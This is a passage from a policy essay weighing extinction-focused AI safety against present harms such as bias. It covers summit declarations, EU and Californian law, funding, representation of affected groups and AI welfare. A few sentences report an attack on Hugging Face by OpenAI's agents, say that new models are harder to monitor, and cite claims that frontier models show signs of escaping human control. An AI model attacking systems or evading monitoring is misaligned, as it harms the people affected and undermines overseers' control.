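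This is the clearest example in the British trace of one concern losing a place that another kept. It still doesn't show that fear of extinction pushed bias out, because there are several other explanations:

- Voters had replaced the government that founded the institute.
- The new one wanted economic growth, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the two steps together.
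- Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, according to the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025).
- Three days before, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed worry about AI safety, and Britain may have wanted to please Washington.

Social-justice critics saw another cause. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interprets the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI, and warns that using advanced models in these ways carries its own security risks.

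The UK government reorganised again in July 2026. It broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as its *Machinery of Government changes* describes. A new AI Taskforce there will pursue growth and better public services. The institute's stated mission is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the government's *AI Security Institute*.

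### What later summits put first

Bletchley was the first of four summits, and the later declarations moved away from its subject. The source for the Paris text is the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the source for the New Delhi text is the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
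|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Priorities, in order | Rights, fairness and bias; then dangers of the most capable models | Wider access to AI; then trustworthy AI and innovation | Wider access to AI; then growth; then security |
| On catastrophe or loss of control | Possible catastrophic harm; problems of control | Praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | "Potential security aspects" |
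| On rights and discrimination | Human rights, fairness, bias | Human rights, gender equality | Neither |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, Business Standard (2025) reported. Both countries, along with China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose programmes are all voluntary.

By 2026, extinction and discrimination had both become less prominent, and access and growth had replaced them. Anyone looking only for a contest between AI safety and AI ethics would miss this shift, because neither concern gained ground as the other lost it.

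The hosts probably explain some of the change. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and India then hosted the first one in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A text also tends to become vaguer when three times as many governments have to accept it. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 (Swissinfo, 2026, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*). If loss of control returns to the top of the declaration there, the incidents of 2026 will be a more likely cause than a sentence from 2023.

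### Which harms the laws count

Declarations don't bind anyone, so the definitions in laws matter more. The EU's AI Act defines risk in two quite different ways. Its high-risk rules are based on what people use a system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, where mistakes can damage health, safety or fundamental rights. The systemic-risk rules are based on how capable a general-purpose model is.

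California's bills resemble the systemic-risk rules. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, and CAIS helped draft it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed a lighter successor, SB 53.

| Rules | Who or what they cover | Harms in the definition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk uses | Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Listed uses: from December 2, 2027. AI inside regulated products: from August 2, 2028 |
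| EU systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
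| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Newsom signed it in September 2025; in effect from January 2026 |

A biased hiring tool that rejects 100,000 people can be high-risk in Europe even if it causes no deaths, but neither Californian definition would cover it. California's civil-rights regulator adopted separate rules on automated hiring decisions, which took effect in October 2025.

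SB 1047 would have required safety testing, created an oversight board and made companies liable. Bareis and colleagues object to its "alarmist" framing, and critics they cite believe such bills steer American politics away from present problems. Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons closer to the EU's high-risk approach. He argued that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. SB 53 kept the focus on catastrophe but replaced most of the controls with transparency rules. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

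The veto would be hard to explain if the extinction narrative had locked in American policy, as Bareis and colleagues suggest. They also argue that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen moved existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. Andreessen is an accelerationist, so those ties are better evidence of influence by opponents of the existential-risk view.

### Europe enforces one half first

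Events in Europe fit the distraction claim better. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, the same day the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Job applicants must wait another 16 months for protections the EU had already promised, while officials in Brussels question companies about dangerous models. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems also don't have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights until December 2027.

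The postponement probably had more to do with reducing the burden on business than with a preference for distant risks such as extinction, though. It belongs to a series of ten packages to simplify EU law, on subjects from farming to defence, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept to their original timetable, and some protections against present harms arrived earlier. Bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. The omnibus also added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

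*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

Its unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities, which will do much of the enforcement on high-risk uses, were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Whether Europe will protect job applicants depends on those national offices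 as well as the date in the law.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the Commission's AI Office sent on August 24. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the exchange for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules.

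These questions are mostly about goal conflict, and their immediate cause was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post. The 2023 statement may have helped create the powers, but the attack gave officials a reason to use them. Officials have not yet fined anyone or removed a model from the market under these rules. An open letter to EU leaders points out that the most demanding duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves.

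### Counting the money

Budgets should be the best test of whether one concern grows at the other's expense, but the published amounts count different things.

| Who offered the money | When | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor Vitalik Buterin, to the Future of Life Institute | 2021 | About $660 million | Market value of one gift of cryptocurrency |
| British government, for its taskforce on advanced models | April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding, as announced |
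| British government, for the Fairness Innovation Challenge | October 2023 | Up to £400,000 | Grants on offer |
| Ten American foundations, for AI in the public interest | November 2023 | Over $200 million | Combined pledges |
| Open Philanthropy, for technical AI safety research | February 2025 | About $40 million | Planned grants from one call over five months |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | October 2025 | $500 million | Pledges over five years |

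No row fits its framing perfectly. The Future of Life Institute also works on nuclear weapons, the British taskforce studied misuse and social harms, and Humanity AI supports education and culture as well as workers' interests.

Funding totals can mislead when they cover different periods. Humanity AI's $500 million pledge is more than 12 times as large as Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals. But the pledge is spread over 60 months and the call over five, which works out to about $8.3 million and $8 million a month. People could use the totals to argue that justice gets far more money, or the monthly rates to argue that the two are nearly equal. Neither comparison covers everything the donors spend.

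The amounts don't suggest that either side gained funding at the other's expense. The foundations that favour work on present harms announced their $200 million on the day the Bletchley summit opened, and several of them joined the larger pledge two years later. Attention to extinction risk may have prompted them to offer more. Displacement could be shown only by records of donors moving grants from work on bias to work on catastrophic risk.

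The British government offered 250 times as much for the taskforce as for the fairness competition. Because both sums came from a single donor, the gap is strong evidence about its priorities in 2023, although testing frontier models also costs more than supporting a few small projects. The gap isn't evidence of displacement, because both programmes were new. After Kyle pointed to the competition as one of the places where his department dealt with bias, the useful follow-up question would have been whether the competition's budget grew when the institute stopped working on bias.

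### Priorities that began elsewhere

Local voters also make some AI policy, independently of open letters and summits. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) found that opponents objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

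Those complaints fit the social-justice framing, since residents bear the burdens while companies elsewhere collect most of the gains. But many voters would oppose any large, noisy building near their homes, whatever was inside it. If companies can't build the data centres somewhere else, the votes will also leave them with less computing power for training advanced models, which people who fear extinction would welcome.

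Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of worries about AI and data centres, and that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier. A dispute over water and electricity could therefore make a treaty on frontier models more likely, though its supporters would be wrong to claim that voters had asked for one.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

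An essay in a party journal is closer to an official speech than to an open letter, but it isn't law. China's economic planning agency announced in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The essay may not have caused this, since the summer's incidents at American companies could explain both the essay and the announcement. The essay could also serve Chinese diplomacy by presenting American companies as reckless. Its influence will be easier to judge once readers can check whether the finished standards require developers to test for loss of control.

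### Does talk of superintelligence serve the companies?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, shares the AI Now Institute's view that companies benefit from warning about the technology they build. He adds that the warnings make executives look indispensable and turn questions about workers and discrimination into abstract puzzles. He believes governments have followed, and that their energy now "clusters around future, speculative systems".

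His examples only partly support this. One is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. He also cites the British institute, which he describes as focused on extreme, hypothetical risks, although its founding mandate included discrimination and its current one includes fraud and child sexual abuse. His third example, the AI Act, also regulates present harms, as he acknowledges. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules fits his complaint better, but the push to cut regulation explains the delay at least as well.

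SB 1047 is a good test of whether companies warn of extinction to get rules that suit them, because the group that organised the extinction statement helped to write the bill. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules were a matter for the federal government. Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, had dismissed fears of extinction, also opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early version but decided after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Since companies with opposing views on extinction both fought the bill, the cost of the rules seems to predict a company's position better than its framing of the risk does.

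O'Sullivan answers that companies use the rhetoric when it brings them power and drop it when it threatens their profits. That fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 well. But under this theory, a company looks as if it is capturing the regulator if it supports a rule, and hypocritical if it opposes one. The theory needs some behaviour that would count against it, such as a company accepting a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

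Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence on whether large AI companies support regulation to shut out start-ups, because the company already published much of what the law requires. The law's design is more informative, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a large company with that aim would want the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic a year later.

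The New Delhi declaration may be the most convenient text for the companies, even though it does not mention superintelligence. It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and imposes no duties on anyone. An official who suspects a company's motives will learn more from its lobbying on particular clauses, and from what those clauses would cost the company, than from how frightening its warnings are.

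## Finding out whose perspectives are missing

A company can lobby over a clause because its lawyers know who is drafting it. Most people the clause will affect have no such contact, and some, such as people not yet born, cannot have any. Their absence can distort a ranking of AI risks, because a danger that only they know about may be left out or described by people who have never faced it.

An affected group consists of people, or other beings, who bear a risk whether or not they use or build AI. An official, funder or editor can audit a ranking to see which of these groups it leaves out:

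1. List the affected groups. For each risk, note who would be hurt, who would pay for the remedy, and whose work keeps the system running. Include those who can't speak for themselves.
2. For each group, ask who defined the risks, meaning who chose the topics and the words for them.
3. Ask who rated the risks, meaning who judged how likely and how bad they are.
4. Ask who decided what to do about them.
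5. Write down a name at each stage, and whether that person decided, advised or only commented. If there was nobody, leave a blank.

It also matters how the person came to be included. A blind engineer, a sociologist who studies blindness and a delegate elected by an association of blind people may all know useful things, but only the delegate can speak for other blind people, because the other two don't have to answer to them.

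### Two expert bodies, counted

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The UN has a separate scientific panel on AI, whose members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

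The counts below come from the safety report's list of contributors and the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The count of company staff on the UN panel comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | A chair and 33 writers | 40 members, 19 of them women |
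| Africa | No writer lists an African institution | Eight African nationals, four of them with posts in Europe or North America |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | No writer lists an institution there | Four nationals, one of them with a post in the United States |
| Big technology companies | No writer lists one | Four members have their main job at an American one |
| Who else comments | Advisers from at least 29 countries, 24 senior advisers, 30 civil-society groups, 18 industry reviewers | Outside experts, whom the panel may consult informally |
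| Outside its scope | Bias, environmental effects, privacy, copyright | Military AI |

Neither list describes anyone as representing workers, disabled people, Indigenous peoples or a religion, although some contributors may belong to those groups. The safety report's civil-society reviewers include Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led Australian consultancy, and Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group that campaigns for future generations. None of the reviewers is a trade union, disability organisation, religious body or animal charity, and none advocates for the people who label training data.

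Invitations to the two-day Bletchley summit in 2023 largely determined which governments could comment on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* in 2026. According to the report, the 30 invited nations could nominate an adviser, as could the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries named. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

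The 33 writers hold a range of opinions about AI risk, and include both Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, and people who work on loss of control. But a team from a few rich countries can disagree a great deal about whether AI will kill everyone and still know very little about how police in Kampala use it.

Bengio, who chairs the safety report, says its scope has narrowed since 2025 because uncertainty is greatest at the frontier of AI capabilities and the UN panel can cover broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible if the panel does cover them. The panel's preliminary report has sections on human rights and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain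 that it emphasises catastrophic risk and covers existing inequalities in much less depth. If they are right, discrimination has lost its place in the safety report without gaining a comparable one in the UN panel's. The United Nations also limits its panel to non-military uses of AI, and the safety report has no section on military uses, so people who live where armies use AI are missing from both reports at the first stage of the audit.

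The UN panel looks much more representative by nationality. Africans make up 20% of it, close to Africa's share of the world's population. UN News (2026) reported that the choice of nominees took geography and gender into account as well as expertise. Counts like these still leave out a lot about each member. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, so he counts as both an African member and a member from an American technology company. Tegawendé Bissyandé holds a chair in Luxembourg but also co-founded an AI research centre in Burkina Faso and co-wrote an African agenda for AI safety.

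Governments disagreed about who should choose the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the bloc of developing countries wanted states to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding them, while richer countries fiercely opposed any such government influence. Both sides had a point, because a government can represent poor people whom the country's professors may not, but it can also suppress findings that embarrass it.

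Broadening the membership didn't make extreme risks a lower priority. At the launch of the preliminary report, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel's emphasis on these risks is only weak evidence that people from every region agree with him. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report, and nearly all 40 are scientists or engineers. Tucker and colleagues point out that the emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The panel hasn't explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so outsiders can't tell whether the members were convinced or a few of them prevailed.

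### Who came to the summits

The share of the UN's 193 member states that endorsed the summit declarations rose from 15% at Bletchley to 30% in Paris and 45% in New Delhi. Endorsements are only a rough guide to attendance, because some governments, such as Britain's in Paris, came but didn't sign.

Counting the governments at a summit does not show which other groups are missing. Just before the Bletchley summit, the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said that it was a closed-door event that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

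Catastrophe took up less space in the later summit declarations as more governments signed, but the UN panel, which has members from every region, kept it prominent. This is probably because the panel is made up of scientists rather than governments. A government may care more about investment than its country's researchers do, so an audit that records only a participant's country, such as "Kenya" or "Nigeria", can't predict which risks that participant will raise.

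### African researchers and African governments

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) borrows its categories from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. But it fills them with different examples. Under malicious use, it discusses facial recognition cameras in Uganda, which police credited with helping to catch more than 836 suspects and which activists fear will be used to track the opposition. Under systemic risks, it includes the dumping of old electronics, with an estimated 15,000 tons arriving at the Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana, and the loss of outsourced office work. Kenya alone has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count.

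They also worry about dependence on foreign companies. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its governments mostly have to rent computing power from American or Chinese firms, and its researchers struggle to test frontier models for themselves. This is a safety problem for a government that can't inspect or replace the systems its hospitals run on, though a European ranking could easily treat it as a commercial one.

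The same words can refer to different dangers. Segun and colleagues put "loss of control" in a heading, then discuss armed groups that might hijack AI-enabled weapons, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and terrorists who use it for propaganda. In all of these cases people lose control to other people, rather than to the AI itself as in the existential-risk case. Someone who merged two surveys by matching the phrase would be combining answers to different questions.

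Researchers found evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries in an index of responsible AI. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages, and policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable first.

African governments stress other concerns, including development. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the Union's AI strategy and 13 national ones. They scored every strategy "high" on development. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI.

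Iluobe and Selvan conclude that these governments pay comparatively little attention to safety. Their own scores are more mixed than that:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Half of the 14 documents score medium-high or better. The conclusion is better supported for what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, such as power concentration, weakened democratic oversight and AI systems with goals harmful to people. Most of the safety passages are instead about disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. But their statement that structural risks get "no attention at all" is too strong, since they report that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms.

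The study doesn't compare Africa with other continents, so it can't show that African governments are unusually careless, and Iluobe and Selvan accept that optimism about AI isn't peculiar to Africa. Official strategies also tend to promise more than governments carry out. Speeches can differ from strategies too, as in Ethiopia, where the strategy scores medium-high on safety and the speeches score low.

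One explanation is that safety is a luxury for a government short of clinics and electricity. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while so many people lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan call this explanation incomplete, because disinformation and surveillance already do damage and because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. They want African governments to give more weight to structural risks, including those from very advanced systems.

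So an organiser who adds one seat for an African participant might get Abiy's hurry, Elumelu's impatience with the subject, Segun and colleagues' emphasis on rights and dependence, or Iluobe and Selvan's concern about the long term. Abiy's and Elumelu's views would probably move extreme risks down a ranking and Iluobe and Selvan's would move them up, while Segun and colleagues' might mainly change what the entries mean.

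### Data workers, Indigenous thinkers and the Vatican

In May 2024, 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Kenya wrote an open letter to President Biden. They described watching murders, rapes and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day and in many cases for less than $2 an hour. They compared their conditions to modern slavery and asked him to hold American technology companies accountable for those conditions.

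Asking whose work keeps an AI system running can reveal harms caused by the remedies themselves, which rankings of risks usually hide. In January 2023, *Time* revealed that OpenAI had used a contractor's workers in Kenya to label violent and sexual text so that it could build a filter for ChatGPT. In a list of risks, such a filter appears as a safeguard for users, with no mention of the workers who had to read the material. Data workers' interests are also more complicated than a demand for less AI, since someone in Nairobi can reasonably fear both what the job does to her and losing it to software.

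In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to stories that place the end of the world in the future. Colonisers already destroyed the societies of many Indigenous peoples, whose descendants live in what their ancestors might have considered a dystopia. Whyte was writing about climate change, not AI, but his argument applies to any list of risks that puts an apocalypse first.

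By Bostrom's definition, the destruction of one people isn't an existential catastrophe as long as humanity keeps its prospects. In a ranking that uses this definition, the permanent loss of a people's land, language and self-government has no row of its own, so it ends up under "discrimination" beside a rejected job application. A ranker could easily give this loss a separate row without rejecting the definition.

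Whyte's history also lends some support to the existential case, because it shows that a society can permanently lose control of its future to more powerful newcomers with different plans. This can happen over generations, with treaties, as well as in a single war. The comparison is limited, because colonisers were people who wanted land, and nobody has shown that an AI system would want anything comparable.

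Religious bodies also mix the framings. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), which Iluobe and Selvan quote, Pope Leo XIV argues that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people determine the morality. He calls for politics capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". His complaint about who decides belongs to the social-justice framing, but many people who fear extinction would welcome his remedy. An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), warned about the power of a few companies and about autonomous weapons that could threaten humanity's survival. The Vatican can't speak for every Catholic, let alone other religions, but including it probably wouldn't remove extreme risks from a list.

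### Who decides what counts as intelligent

Some groups would change the question before anyone rates the answers. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) draw on feminist scholarship and social studies of science to examine how researchers and companies define artificial general intelligence. They argue that calling behaviour intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes and praises it, so defining intelligence requires deciding what is worth doing well.

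OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". Unpaid care, such as raising a child or looking after a parent, falls outside that test, though whole economies depend on it. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Some definitions require a machine to perform physical tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, while a widely used framework from 2023 leaves them out.

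Most definitions also treat intelligence as something an individual has, even though people solve many problems in groups. And most assume that it consists of achieving goals, whatever they are, which is the idea behind Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as intelligence too, and that developers who believed this might build systems able to object to their instructions. Such systems would alarm people who fear loss of control but might reassure people who fear a tyrant with an obedient AI.

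These choices affect a ranking because surveys ask forecasters when AI will pass a given test, and rewording the test can move their answers by decades. But a dangerous ability remains dangerous however intelligence is defined. A system that can break into a power grid threatens the people who depend on the grid, even if it fails a test such as making coffee. A list of specific abilities is therefore more useful to an official than a predicted date for a milestone.

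Disabled people have long been judged by other people's definitions of ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite disability advocates who object that standard intelligence tests ignore what someone can do in a wider social setting. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre for inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing self-driving vehicle software with data about a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In the simulations, the software drove into her. Its developers promised that it would learn, but after more training it drove into her again with greater confidence.

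This is one story about older software, so it gives little evidence of how often such things happen. It does raise the question of whether a more capable system gets better for people who are unlike most of its training data or only becomes more certain, which an average score wouldn't show. Disabled people don't share one view of AI. Many blind people use it every day to read labels and describe photographs, and a pause that protected them from one danger could also delay a tool they want.

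### Those who cannot speak

Future people count for more than anyone else in the usual existential-risk calculation, yet they are absent from every stage of the audit. Others have to speak for them, and different spokespeople may have different priorities. A longtermist may stress that future people should exist at all, while a campaigner against surveillance may stress that they shouldn't inherit a police state nobody can remove. Wales has had a public commissioner for future generations since 2016, who is identifiable, has a legal duty and faces criticism, unlike someone who merely claims to act for 10 quadrillion people.

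Animals have fewer advocates in AI policy. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse point out in *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022) that AI already affects animals, for example in factory farms and through self-driving cars. Software that detects disease early could spare chickens pain, but it could also let farmers pack more of them into a shed. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person, so anyone ranking AI risks who gives animals any weight may need to add a row near the top. Giving them no weight is also a moral judgement, and anyone who makes it should say so.

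Whether AI systems themselves can be harmed is even more contested. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported that month in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* The rule, which took effect on November 12, covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the rule is an easy precaution and doesn't imply that they suffer.

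Suleyman maintains that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026) reports that he also calls protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, but researchers could test this second claim by training two copies of a model, one with statements that its welfare matters and one without, and comparing how each responds to being shut down. The claim also applies more to what companies teach their models than to a rule about what customers may do.

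Neither company is a neutral spokesperson, since each sells the systems whose interests it describes. Asking a model doesn't settle the matter either, because its developer trained it on human writing and influenced how it talks about itself. People outside Silicon Valley are also considering the question. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis and three other Indigenous writers ask how AI might fit into traditions that already recognise obligations to beings other than humans.

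In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warns that utilitarians at AI companies could take concern for AI much too far. Total utilitarians want to maximise the total well-being of all beings that can feel, with no special place for humans. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than people and get more of it from each unit of energy, this theory would favour giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such systems would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

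Small weights can have large effects. Suppose a trillion AI systems run at once, and an official gives each one-hundredth of a person's weight. Together they would count for as much as 10 billion people, more than are now alive.

Hendrycks also points out an ambiguity in the term "existential risk" that anyone ranking such risk should resolve. The term can mean the end of Earth-originating intelligent life or the end of humanity. A future in which happy machines replace humanity would count under the second definition but might not under the first. Most people who say they fear extinction presumably mean human extinction.

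His evidence about the companies is weaker. He relies on staff members' links to effective altruism, a movement he describes as aligned with utilitarianism, and on Andrew Critch's guess, not based on a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior. The AI researcher David Krueger similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Krueger pointed to public comments, which show that such people exist but not how many there are.

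Many utilitarians work to prevent human extinction. Someone who cares about happy machines also has a reason to fear a misaligned one, since it might not be happy or create anything that is. Hendrycks suggests that the US government might one day block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. That would exclude a perspective because of its conclusions, and a different government could use the same power against people who want to slow AI down.

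He prefers Eigenism, a theory in which a person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. It explains why parents put their own children first, and it avoids handing the future to machines. But an engineer in San Francisco has very little connection to a content moderator in Nairobi, so a ranking based on connection could leave out many of the groups the audit is supposed to find.

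### Does being affected make someone right?

The main objection is that being exposed to a risk doesn't make anyone good at estimating it. If hiring software wrongly rejects a woman, she learns something about that software but nothing about the odds that a future system will escape human control. Someone who wants accurate probabilities should ask people with good forecasting records.

This is correct about probabilities, but a ranking also depends on other terms in the risk formula used earlier. Forecasting skill helps with p, the probability. People who have lived through something like the event often know most about h, the harm to each person. Expertise cannot settle w, the weight on that harm, because it is a question of values, and people outside the industry have as much right to answer it as people inside.

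People affected by a system can change how its risks are ranked without forecasting anything. In an invented example, a fault in a benefits system has a 5% chance of delaying payments to 10,000 disabled claimants. Officials count each delay as one unit of harm, so the expected loss is 500 units. A fault in a tax system has a 1% chance of causing one unit of harm to each of 100,000 people, so its expected loss is 1,000 units and it ranks first. The claimants then explain that a missed payment means losing the carer who gets them out of bed. If the officials accept that this is three times as bad as they had assumed, the expected loss from the benefits system rises to 1,500 units and it ranks first.

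Affected people can also improve the estimate of p when the harm is already happening, because part of that estimate is a count of cases. Segun and colleagues report that in 2020 Meta's moderation software for the Middle East and North Africa flagged posts incorrectly 77% of the time, and that Meta also failed to catch hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. People reading the posts in their own languages could notice both failures well before an analyst in California.

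Neither exposure nor a job in AI guarantees good judgement about unprecedented events. In 2025, Segun and colleagues doubted that the current design of language models could overcome problems such as unreliable mathematics, but the proofs of 2026 have made that doubt out of date. This doesn't weaken their description of surveillance in Uganda. The AI Futures Project, whose members forecast AI professionally, didn't expect such a large speed-up in 2026 either.

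Experts also bring their own values, often without saying so. If Hendrycks is right about AI companies, some of the people best placed to estimate p hold values that most of the public would reject. An official can use their probabilities without adopting their weights if the report keeps the two separate.

Affected people can also be wrong about h. They may have met only the worst cases, or they may have something to gain from a remedy. Their claims about losing a carer deserve the same checking as a company's claims about the cost of a safeguard, including how many people this happens to and how anyone knows.

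### Signs of token inclusion

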